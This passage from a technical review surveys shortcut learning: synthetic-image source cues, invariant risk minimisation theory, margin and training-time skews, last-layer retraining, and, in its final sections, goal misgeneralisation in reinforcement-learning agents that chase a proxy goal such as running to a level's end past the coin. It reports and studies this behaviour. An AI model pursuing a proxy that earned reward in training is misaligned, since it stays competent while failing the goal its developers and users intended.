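*Synthetic Simplicity* (Babu, Sathish and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence. They trained a network to distinguish two-chamber from four-chamber views of the heart in ultrasound images. In the extreme version, all the two-chamber training images were real and all the four-chamber ones were synthetic. The network did well on new images that followed this pattern, but its accuracy was close to zero on synthetic two-chamber images and real four-chamber ones. It had learned to distinguish real images from synthetic ones, although the number of chambers predicted the label equally well in the training data.

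The effect largely disappeared when each view had about as many real images as synthetic ones. The same pattern appeared with handwritten digits, though accuracy declined more gradually as source and label became more closely linked.

A clinic that generates images only of a rare disease could realistically face this problem. The test matches the waterbird example less closely, because there the source predicts the class only in combination with the background. A network may find that combination harder to learn than a simple difference between real and synthetic images.

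Qraitem and colleagues provide indirect evidence. In networks trained on both real and synthetic pictures, the internal features of the two kinds formed separate clusters. The networks also seemed to rely on generation errors in some synthetic pictures, such as a dog's paw with three toes instead of four. Neither observation shows how much the source affected accuracy on real pictures.

### Training on synthetic pictures first

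Their remedy is to train the network on the two sources separately, first on a balanced synthetic set, where the background doesn't predict the class, and then on the real pictures. All the pictures at each stage come from the same source, so the network can't use the source to tell the classes apart.

They tested this on pictures of large and small dogs, and of landbirds and waterbirds, in which 95% to 99.9% of each class had its usual background. The synthetic pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open image generator. The figures are worst-group accuracy on real pictures, in per cent, averaged over the correlation strengths.

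| Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real pictures only | 30.6 |
| Synthetic pictures only | 51.2 |
| Mixed, with synthetic pictures filling the small groups | 59.5 |
| Mixed, with a balanced synthetic set | 48.9 |
| Real first, then synthetic | 59.6 |
| Synthetic first, then real | 72.6 |

Training on synthetic pictures first was clearly best, but both mixtures did much better than real pictures alone. The benefit of the added variety outweighed any harm from the new cue.

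Keeping the sources apart can't fully explain the best result, because training in the reverse order also keeps them apart and scored 13 points lower. Finishing with real pictures probably matters too, since the network is tested on real pictures. But this second stage exposes the network to the original correlation again, so it could relearn the shortcut if the stage went on too long.

Another test is hard to reconcile with the idea that the mark is the main problem. The researchers blurred and otherwise degraded the synthetic pictures in a face dataset, which should make them easier to tell from real ones. Worst-group accuracy fell by about 7 points for both mixtures and by almost as much (5.6 points) for the two-stage method. But the results varied a lot between runs, and the network may already have been able to recognise the undegraded pictures as synthetic.

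A developer who prefers to mix the sources can treat each combination of class, background and source as a separate group and give the small groups more weight. With a balanced synthetic set, methods that corrected for these groups raised average worst-group accuracy across three datasets from 52.6% to 69.0%, close to the 70.3% that the two-stage method reached on its own. Part of that improvement comes from correcting the original correlation in the real pictures.

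Later work supports training in two stages. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) found that training first on synthetic chest X-rays and then on real ones improved accuracy and fairness between patient groups in tests on five international datasets.

Mixing real and synthetic pictures can also work well. In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) sorted each class into clusters of similar pictures, generated more pictures for the rare clusters, and trained a network on both the real and synthetic pictures. They then retrained only its last layer on a small synthetic set with equal numbers from each cluster. The network reached 89.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without background labels. The retraining may help for the same reason as the two-stage method, because it uses only synthetic pictures, so recognising a picture's source can't improve classification.

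### Whether better generators remove the mark

Newer generators produce much more convincing pictures, but looking real to people is not enough. *AI-Generated Images* (2026) cites a finding that people correctly identify pictures as real or synthetic only 61% of the time, while the best automatic detectors do far better.

In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) compared 13 open image generators released between 2022 and 2025. They trained classifiers entirely on each generator's pictures and tested them on real photographs. When the prompts contained only the class name, newer generators generally gave worse results, partly because their pictures were less varied. Detailed prompts helped with overall composition but did little for fine texture, which remained noticeably different from that of photographs.

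Part of that difference comes from the component that compresses and reconstructs pictures in these generators. When the researchers passed real photographs through this component and trained on the results, accuracy based on fine detail alone fell from 51.6% to about 37%. The drop was almost the same for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) and Flux (2024). In principle, a developer could pass the real photographs through the same component so that both sources showed its effects, but other differences would remain.

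Some detectors fail on the newest pictures. *Fleet* (2026) reports that two detectors that caught at least 97% of the pictures from several older generators caught almost none from Nano Banana Pro, a recent Google model. But those detectors had not been adapted to Nano Banana Pro. A classifier that trains on thousands of a generator's pictures is much more likely to learn that generator's mark, especially if the mark helps to predict the label.

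The evidence on newer generators is indirect. Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained only on synthetic pictures, so their classifiers could not learn to rely on differences between sources. Luo and colleagues mixed the sources but used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older generator. A direct test would repeat the heart ultrasound experiment with a current generator and check whether accuracy still collapses when the sources are swapped.

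## How many training environments are needed to rule out every unintended cue

Developers can only edit or balance the cues they know about. Data from several environments, such as hospitals or camera sites, might also deal with the unknown ones. A cue's link to the label is probably spurious if it varies between environments, as the link between grass and cows does. The intended feature should be the one whose link to the label stays the same in every environment.

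Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with three quantities. *X*₁ is random with variance σ². *Y*, the quantity to predict, is *X*₁ plus noise of the same variance. *X*₂ is *Y* plus noise of variance 1, so it is an effect of *Y*. Suppose σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The table gives the best weights for predicting *Y*.

| Inputs used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| *X*₁ only | 1 | 1 |
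| *X*₂ only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Standard training would put nearly all the weight on *X*₂, which follows *Y* closely. But if something else changes *X*₂ in a later environment, the model's predictions can be wrong by any amount. Only a model that uses *X*₁ alone would learn the same weight in both environments.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM). It divides the model into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier *w*, which uses them to predict the label. IRM looks for features for which the same classifier is the best one in every training environment:

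$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

Here *R*ᵉ is the average loss in environment *e*. The condition should exclude a representation that includes grass, because the best weight for grass differs between countries.

This problem is hard to solve because each condition is itself an optimisation problem. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier at the number 1 and adds a penalty of strength λ:

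$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\bigl\lVert\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\bigr\rVert^2$$

The penalty is zero if scaling all the model's outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in any environment.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tests its method, IRM, on pictures of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The label was whether the digit was below five, but a quarter of the labels were reversed at random, so the digit's shape predicted the label correctly only 75% of the time. The colour matched the label in 80% of the pictures in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test pictures. Standard training reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, not far below the 73.0% test accuracy of a network trained and tested on grey digits.

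That comparison favoured IRM. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that the original researchers chose IRM's settings partly by its accuracy in the test environment, which developers would not have. With randomly chosen settings, IRM still clearly beat standard training. But when Kamath and colleagues chose the settings using only the training environments, IRM's test loss was higher than that of a model that always outputs zero.

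### One more environment than there are unintended features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments IRM needs in a simple model. The label *y* is +1 or −1, and each example has intended features *z*_c and unintended features *z*_e:

$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

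The mean μ_e and variance σ_e² of the unintended features depend on the environment, while those of the intended features are the same in every environment. The learner receives only a mixture of all the features, but it has unlimited data, and each example is labeled with its environment.

Let *E* be the number of training environments and *d*_e the number of unintended features. If the inputs are a linear mixture of intended and unintended features, exact invariant risk minimization (IRM) finds the best rule based only on intended features when *E* > *d*_e. When *E* ≤ *d*_e, its optimal solution generally uses unintended features too.

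The reason is that unintended features can be combined. A combination with weights *p* looks stable if the same classifier is best for it in every environment, which requires

$$p\cdot\mu_e=c\,\sigma_e^2\quad\text{for every } e$$

for some constant *c*. This gives *E* equations with *d*_e + 1 unknowns, namely the weights and *c*. With *d*_e environments or fewer, there are too few equations to rule out every combination. One more environment is generally enough.

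Suppose there are two unintended features, each with variance 1. When the label is +1, their means are (2, 0) in one training environment and (0, 2) in the other. There is also one intended feature, with mean 1 and variance 1 in every environment. The model is later used in an environment where the unintended means are (−1, −1). The table gives the accuracy of several rules in per cent.

| Rule based on | First training environment | Second training environment | New environment |
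|---|---|---|---|
| First unintended feature | 97.7 | 50.0 | 15.9 |
| Second unintended feature | 50.0 | 97.7 | 15.9 |
| Sum of the two | 92.1 | 92.1 | 7.9 |
| Intended feature | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Intended feature and the sum | 95.8 | 95.8 | 28.2 |

A developer who checked the unintended features separately would reject both, because each is useless in one of the training environments. But their sum, divided by √2 to keep its variance at 1, has a mean of about 1.41 in both environments, so it looks stable. It also predicts the label better than the intended feature does.

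IRM chooses the rule in the last row, which has the lowest training error of the rules that meet its condition. Training a linear classifier the standard way on equal amounts of data from the two environments gives the same rule, so IRM offers no protection here. More data from the same environments wouldn't help either.

Including the environment at (−1, −1) in training would show that the mean of the sum changes, and no other combination of the two features would then look stable. But an environment at (1, 1) would not help, because the sum has the same mean there as at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The same is true of every other point on the line through those two, such as (3, −1), so training on a hundred environments on that line would be no better than training on two.

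Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested the threshold in a simulation with six unintended features. IRM usually did no better than standard training with up to six environments, and it failed badly when the correlations reversed. With seven or more, it did far better under the same reversal. They had to tune IRM carefully because it often collapsed to the same solution as standard training.

Few real datasets are likely to reach the threshold. Beery and colleagues trained a wildlife classifier on pictures from ten camera sites, which by this count could rule out at most nine unintended features. A background alone can vary in more than nine ways, including its colours, textures, light and vegetation.

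The count applies only to environments that developers find rather than make. If a developer randomises a feature so that its mean is zero for both labels, one environment is enough, because giving the feature weight would not help standard training fit that data. Swapping image backgrounds does this, but only for the background, a cue the developer already knows about.

### When the features are not a linear mixture

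The pixels of a photograph are a non-linear mixture of shape and scenery. For such mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a more discouraging result about the penalised form of IRM. They construct a representation that passes on only the intended features for inputs close to the training environments, and all features for other inputs.

On the training data, this model is almost indistinguishable from the ideal one. With 100 unintended features, for example, one version of it differs from the ideal model on at most about four training examples in a million, so its penalty is tiny. But in an environment far enough from all the training environments, it behaves like a model trained the standard way. If the correlations there are reversed strongly enough, nearly all its answers are wrong.

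The training environments can exclude such a model only if they cover roughly the whole range of later environments. But with that much coverage, standard training should do about as well as IRM.

The theorem shows that this model exists and scores well, but it doesn't show that an optimiser would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction depends on training environments that barely overlap, because the representation can then memorise where each one lies.

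### More environments do not always help

IRMv1 can fail even with infinitely many environments. Kamath and colleagues show this with a simplified version of the coloured digits, in which the digit predicts the label correctly 90% of the time. The colour predicts it correctly 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other, but only 10% in the test. The table gives the squared loss of each method's ideal solution (lower is better).

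| Method | Colour right 80% | Colour right 75% | Colour right 10% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with the strongest penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on the colour even more than standard training does. Adding any number of environments in which the colour is right more than 72% of the time does not change this result.

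The explanation lies in the penalty. With squared loss and labels of +1 and −1, the penalty for a model *f* is zero in an environment when

$$\mathbb E[f(X)^2]=\mathbb E[f(X)\,Y]$$

For a given model, both sides of the test's equation vary linearly with the colour's reliability. If they are equal in two environments, they are equal in all of them, so a model that uses colour and passes in two environments will pass in every other one. Exact IRM is stricter because it requires the average label for each model output to be the same in every environment. Two environments are then enough to reject any rule that uses colour.

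The practical damage in this example is limited because all three models classify by the digit. IRMv1 makes the same decisions as the others, but with misplaced confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on pictures with these proportions, IRMv1 and standard training had about the same test loss. The comparison was less favourable to IRMv1 when the network processed digit and colour separately.

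How environments can differ may matter more than how many there are. Suppose a single number describes each environment, such as how reliably colour predicts the label. If the inputs have finitely many possible values and the data depend on that number through an analytic function, whose behaviour over a small range determines its behaviour everywhere, then almost any two environments are enough for exact invariant risk minimisation (IRM). If the dependence is only continuous, training on every environment in a quarter of the range may not be enough, because the pattern can change outside it.

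### Cases where two environments are enough

For an input with *d* dimensions and a representation of rank *r* (roughly, one that keeps *r* independent features), the theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues requires at least *d* − *r* + *d*/*r* environments, which comes to 100 when *d* = 100 and *r* = 10. They call this pessimistic, because two environments were often sufficient in their experiments. The coloured-digit experiment doesn't contradict the threshold, however, because colour was the only unintended cue, so two environments were still one more than the number of cues.

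Later methods need fewer environments because they assume more. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, use the same linear model as Rosenfeld and colleagues but compare how widely the features spread. For examples of one class, they subtract the covariance matrix in one environment from that in another:

$$\Sigma_1-\Sigma_2=(\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2)\,BB^{\mathsf T}$$

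Two environments are enough, however many unintended features there are. The method subtracts the spread of the inputs in one environment from their spread in the other. The intended features have the same spread in both, so they cancel out. The directions that remain are the ones along which the unintended features enter the input, which the matrix *B* describes. The method then trains a classifier on the other directions.

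In the worked example, this method would identify no unintended features, because both variances are 1 and their difference is zero. If the variance in the second environment were 2, the method would identify both unintended features at once. But the method depends on the intended features having the same spread in every environment. If photographers in one country photographed cows from many angles and those in another only from the side, the spread of the shape would differ too, and the method could discard the shape along with the grass.

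More classes can also reduce the number of environments needed. When the unintended features differ enough between classes, a related method by Wang and colleagues needs *d*_e/*k* + 1 environments for *k* classes, rounding the fraction up. With 100 unintended features and ten classes, it needs 11 environments instead of 101.

In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), a team that included three of IRM's inventors, tested IRMv1 and two other methods on six small artificial problems. None of the three methods passed all six tests. On one pair of problems with five unintended features, IRMv1 came close to the best possible result at about six environments, as the threshold predicts. On a problem modeled on the cows and camels, standard training did better than IRMv1, and with three environments both misclassified 40% to 50% of the examples. A perfect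 rule existed, but the signal from the animal was a hundred times weaker than the signal from the background. Extra environments don't remove that obstacle, because training can still rely on a strong cue after the data have ruled it out.

### Asking for less than every environment

More recent theory lowers the requirement. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, treat the training environments as a random sample from some source, such as all the hospitals in a country. They look for a rule *h* whose error is at most τ in all but a fraction γ of the environments from that source:

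$$\Pr_{D\sim\mathcal P}\bigl[\mathrm{err}_D(h)\le\tau\bigr]\ \ge\ 1-\gamma$$

They assume that some available rule does better than τ by a small margin α in every environment. Their method chooses the rule whose worst error across the training environments is lowest.

The number of environments required depends on the domain shattering dimension, which is the size of the largest set of environments that the available rules can divide in every possible way into "good" ones, with error below τ − α, and "bad" ones, with error above τ. This dimension is at most on the order of *d* log(1/α), where *d* is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of rules is. If the environments are all very similar, the domain shattering dimension is 1.

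This guarantee helps a developer who wants a model that works at most hospitals, but it doesn't identify the intended feature. A rule that relied on grass and erred on 20% of the pictures in every country would satisfy an error limit of 30%. The environments where a shortcut fails completely may also be rare enough to fall within the permitted fraction γ.

The number of examples in each environment also matters. According to Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, the number required per environment has the form *a*/*E* + *b*, where *E* is the number of environments, so it falls as environments are added but never below *b*. However, the proof assumes that one shared classifier fits the training data at least as well as separate classifiers fitted to each environment, when the reverse is true. The result is therefore reliable only if the same rule is best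 in every environment, which is usually not the case when a spurious correlation varies between them.

Zheng also reports, from earlier work with Teng, that a few very different environments can be as good as many similar ones. In the worked example, for instance, one environment at (−1, −1) exposed the combined cue, which no number of environments at (1, 1) would have done.

Adding environments can also rule out useful cues. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) argues that each additional environment shrinks the set of features that are stable in all of them. A method that keeps only those features may then discard a cue that is reliable in most environments, as habitat is for many wild animals.

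### Which assumptions real data meet

IRM requires a record of where each example was taken. Data from hospitals and camera sites usually includes one, but pictures collected from the web often don't. Dividing a dataset at random doesn't solve this, because the parts would all show the same correlations. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that dividing it by an arbitrary property can even create new spurious correlations.

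Real data rarely meet the other conditions exactly. In a finite sample, even the intended feature's relation to the label differs slightly between environments by chance. Kamath and colleagues note that probably no useful rule would then pass the exact test, so developers have to allow some deviation, and there is no established way to choose how much. The underlying relation may also differ, for example if two hospitals label the same disease differently.

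The assumption of linearity is another problem. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the guarantees for IRM to polynomial relations, but the number of environments needed then grows on the order of *n*ᵖ for *n* input dimensions and degree *p*. With 100 dimensions and degree 2, that is around 10,000 environments. Wang and colleagues consider real data too complex for their method to handle directly, so they apply it to the features inside a trained network. This consistently raised worst-group accuracy on several real datasets, although the linear theory doesn't guarantee it.

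How the labels arise also matters. If people label pictures by looking at the animal, the background adds no information once the animal is recognised. Ahuja and colleagues show that in such cases standard training and IRM both learn the right rule with enough data, provided that the model can represent it and every environment covers the full range of inputs. Waterbirds fits this description fairly well, but its training set has so few birds on mismatched backgrounds that a guarantee for unlimited data is little help.

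IRM helps more when the cue contains information that the intended feature lacks. For example, if the label comes from a biopsy, an X-ray may not settle the diagnosis, and knowing which hospital took the scan can improve the prediction. Ahuja and colleagues tested four versions of the coloured digits. IRM beat standard training in the three where the colour added information about the label, and neither method was clearly better in the fourth. In one of those three, where a hidden common cause linked the colour to the label, IRM still misclassified 45% of the test pictures, compared with about 70% for standard training.

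Kamath and colleagues cite a broad comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, in which standard training with current networks and data augmentation matched the best specialised methods on data from new environments. This result favours diversifying the data before changing the training objective, but it doesn't show that the models rely only on the intended features.

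## How many exceptions it takes before a model drops a shortcut

The 240 exceptions in Waterbirds don't stop standard training from relying on the background. This conflicts with premise 4, that training settles on the intended feature once the shortcut sometimes fails. The premise can seem almost certain to hold because an animal's shape always distinguishes a cow from a camel, while the landscape gives the wrong answer for every cow on sand, so a model that minimises its training error has no obvious reason to keep using the landscape.

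In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied why models rely on shortcuts even in deliberately easy tasks, where the intended feature predicts the label perfectly and is no harder to use than the shortcut. They found two causes, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

### When the exceptions are too easy

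Geometric skew concerns how difficult the exceptions are. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and predicts a class from the sign of the total. If such a classifier can classify every training example correctly, standard training approaches the max-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example.

Suppose one number describes the animal's shape. It is positive for cows, negative for camels, and close to zero for animals that are hard to make out. A second number describes the landscape and is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Thousands of pictures show cows on grass, and the lowest shape value among them is 0.5. The few cows on sand are all easy to recognise, and their lowest shape value is 2. The camel pictures are the same with both signs reversed. The last two columns show how far each picture lies from the boundary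 under two rules, with a negative number for a wrong answer.

| Cow picture | Shape | Landscape | Shape only | 0.8 × shape + 0.6 × landscape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest ordinary picture | 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Hardest exception in training | 2 | −1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| New, harder exception | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

Both rules classify the whole training set correctly. The combined rule keeps every training picture at least 1 unit from the boundary, compared with 0.5 for shape alone. It is therefore the max-margin classifier, but it misclassifies the new exception.

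If the training set contained a single cow on sand with a shape value of 0.5, and a corresponding camel on grass, the max-margin classifier would ignore the landscape. Adding more exceptions helps mainly because it raises the chance of including difficult ones. Nagarajan and colleagues found that separating handwritten digits or small photographs takes larger weights as the number of examples grows, and they suspect that larger sets contain rarer, harder examples. When they added a two-valued cue to the digits and reversed it in the test, the max-margin classifier's accuracy fell steadily as the training correlation between the cue and the label increased.

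### When the exceptions are too few

Statistical skew concerns the number of exceptions and arises because training stops after a finite time. To isolate it, suppose the shape feature is exactly +1 for every cow and −1 for every camel, so that no animal is harder to classify than another. The max-margin classifier then gives the landscape no weight, however rare the exceptions are.

Training takes a long time to get there. If a share *p* of the pictures is ordinary, the first step changes the weights of shape and landscape in the ratio 1 to 2*p* − 1. With 5% exceptions, the landscape gets 90% as much weight as the shape. Later steps correct this slowly, because the steps shrink as the loss falls. With an exponential loss, the landscape's weight levels off at

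$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is 1.47 with 5% exceptions, 0.55 with 25% and zero with 50%. The weight of the shape keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the training time. To halve the landscape's relative weight, a developer would have to roughly square the training time.

This remaining weight causes no errors on pictures like those in training, because the shape still outweighs the landscape, but it does cause errors when the shape is fainter or the landscape more striking than in training.

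Nagarajan and colleagues trained neural networks on two versions of each image, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. They repeated the matching versions until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Repetition adds no harder examples, so it creates no geometric skew, but the networks still relied more on the cue.

The same reasoning suggests that resampling is limited, because it adds copies of the exceptions but no harder ones. Swapping backgrounds corrects both skews, because it also gives the difficult birds unusual backgrounds. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that linear models in these easy tasks do not rely on the cue when neither skew is present.

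### Memorising the exceptions

A model can also memorise the exceptions, as ResNet-50 apparently did on Waterbirds. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One was the intended feature, which always matched the label. Another was the shortcut, which matched the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large. The other 298 were random noise.

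The classifier reached 100% accuracy in training. On test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training set. It had used the shortcut to classify the ordinary examples and the noise to classify the roughly 100 exceptions. Each exception has its own pattern of noise, so small weights on those patterns can correct the exceptions while hardly affecting the other examples. New exceptions have different noise, and the classifier got only about 30% of them right.

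The model therefore kept the shortcut despite ten per cent exceptions and a perfect intended feature. It did so because the shortcut was larger. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut has as much effect as a weight of 1 on the intended feature, and standard training favours solutions with small weights. The model did not have an unusual capacity to memorise, since it had fewer weights than training examples.

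Image networks show the same pattern. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), networks often classified every exception in the training set correctly, but in several cases their worst-group accuracy on new images was below 10%.

Puli and colleagues propose changing the loss. A classifier that relies on the shortcut is much more confident about ordinary examples than about exceptions. Their loss functions penalise too much confidence as well as too little, which pushes the classifier towards equal confidence on all examples. In their linear task, a classifier must use only the intended feature to achieve this. The new losses also reduced shortcut learning in image and language tasks, without shortcut labels during training.

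### Cues that are easier to use

Shortcuts are often simpler than the intended feature, which makes it harder to get a model to drop them. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary it needs, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. In one test, they placed a handwritten 0 above a picture of a car and a handwritten 1 above a picture of a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but the networks relied entirely on the digit. On artificial data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when it allowed at most 95% accuracy and more complex features allowed 100%.

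In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it. When they trained ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the class, it favoured the larger shape even when that shape's colour was less reliable. In tests with artificial data, models relied too much on a cue that was right 85% of the time, over a feature that was right 90% of the time, once the cue was 64 times as strong in the input. Deeper networks showed a larger bias.

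Linear models showed little bias in these tests by Hermann and colleagues, whose data contained no noise. This seems to contradict Puli and colleagues, but their classifier could use noise in its data to memorise the exceptions.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for which feature a network learns first. If β_s is the strength of the shortcut, β_c the strength of the intended feature and α the share of ordinary examples, the network learns the shortcut first when

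$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c$$

When 5% of the examples are exceptions, a network learns the shortcut first if the shortcut is only about 11% stronger than the intended feature. If the shortcut is twice as strong, at least 25% of the examples must be exceptions to prevent this, and if it is ten times as strong, the threshold is 45%. These thresholds come from a simplified model of very wide networks and cover only early training, and nobody can determine the two strengths from a real dataset. But they explain why no single percentage of exceptions works for every task.

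### Features the network has learned but does not use

A network that relies on the background can still have learned about birds. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of exceptions, then tested it on ordinary test images and on birds against a plain grey background. The figures are worst-group accuracy in per cent.

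| Exceptions in training | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced) | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 5% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| None | 38.4 | 94.0 |

Without a misleading background, the network recognised birds almost equally well in all three cases, so the exceptions mainly changed how it combined information about the bird and the background.

Some of what the network had learned came from earlier training on ImageNet, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with a digit stacked above a second picture, which was the intended feature. When the top digit always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was zero. When 1% of the images were exceptions, a simple classifier using the network's internal features could identify the lower picture almost as accurately as a network trained on the lower pictures alone. With no exceptions, the classifier still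 did well when the lower picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but less well when it was a car or truck. A few exceptions may therefore be enough for a network to learn a difficult feature, though not to rely on it.

This suggests a remedy that takes little compute. The last layer of a network assigns weights to the features that the earlier layers extract. Last-layer retraining keeps the earlier layers fixed and fits a new last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

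| Task | Standard training | After last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 |
| Hair colour in celebrity portraits | 46.9 | 88.3 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 65.9 | 74.7 |
| Toxic online comments | 55.6 | 70.1 |

The gains cost some average accuracy, which fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds.

With this method, a developer needs fewer exceptions but still needs some. In the comparison reported in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, the method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.7% to 15.1% without them. The network probably still had good bird features, but if every bird in the retraining set is on its usual background, nothing in that set favours those features over the background.

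*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025) tested this more finely by varying the size of the small groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the large ones, separately for the original training and for the retraining. Retraining clearly helped only when the groups were better balanced in the retraining set than in the original training set. The results were close to those of a whole network trained on data with the same balance. The paper also found that some earlier methods that seemed to work without balanced data balance the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples the network gets wrong.

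The earlier layers can also limit a model. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by choosing features from all layers.

Texture is another shortcut. When texture and shape point to different classes, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classifies by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on images without their original textures. Training the whole network on such images gives 81.4%.

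### Agents that learn by reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent chooses actions and adjusts its behaviour, or policy, to collect more reward. A shortcut here is a goal other than the intended one that earns nearly the same reward in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation as an agent staying competent in a new situation but pursuing the wrong goal.

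In the video game CoinRun, an agent crosses a level full of obstacles to reach a coin. A program generated widely varied training levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. The varied levels had taught it to handle obstacles, but in all of them the end of the level still predicted the reward perfectly.

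Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this behaviour, and more randomisation reduced it further. An agent that runs to the right may hit a coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch the coin's position if the coin were invisible. Even the agent trained without any moved coins hit the coin slightly more often than this baseline, which suggests that the coin had some influence on it.

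A further test showed that the agent's two parts had learned different shortcuts, and neither had learned to look for the coin. The critic, which estimates future reward, gave the highest values to positions next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. The actor, which chooses moves, had learned to move right. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

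In a second game, a mouse searched a maze for cheese that was always in the top right corner. The researchers gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear. The agent did better on fully random mazes but kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, probably because these exceptions were mild. If the cheese is always near the corner, heading for the corner first adds only a few steps, whereas a coin in the middle of a CoinRun level makes the shortcut fail outright.

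Exceptions can also be present in every run and still have little effect. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields gave protection but no reward. During the first 25 steps, monsters were almost always around, so shields were nearly always worth collecting. An agent trained on 25-step games kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone, even though its training data distinguished the two goals by rewarding apples and never shields. Agents trained on 100-step games often met situations without monsters and didn't have this problem.

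Developers who retrain a model on more diverse data add exceptions after it has learned the shortcut, and this order may matter. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 96 agents to find one coloured shape in a maze and then another. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. If the two targets shared a feature, such as being red, the agents learned to value the new feature less than they otherwise would have. However, the mazes in these tests contained only one object at a time, so the second stage did not penalise the old preference, whereas retraining on real exceptions would.

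### Why rare exceptions may not count

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain mathematically in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why a small share of exceptions can fail to make a model drop a shortcut. Training rarely finds the best policy, so they assume that it may stop at any policy whose average reward is within a tolerance ε of the best. Rewards range from 0 to 1, so if the share of exceptions is no greater than ε, some policy that always pursues the shortcut is close enough to the best for training to stop there.

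Suppose the tolerance is 1% and exceptions make up 0.1% of the training levels. Even if the shortcut policy gets no reward in the exceptions, its average reward is at most 0.001 below the best, within the permitted 0.01. With 1% exceptions, the loss is at most 0.01, which is still just acceptable. If the tolerance were 0.1%, the same 1% of exceptions could reduce its average reward by ten times the permitted amount.

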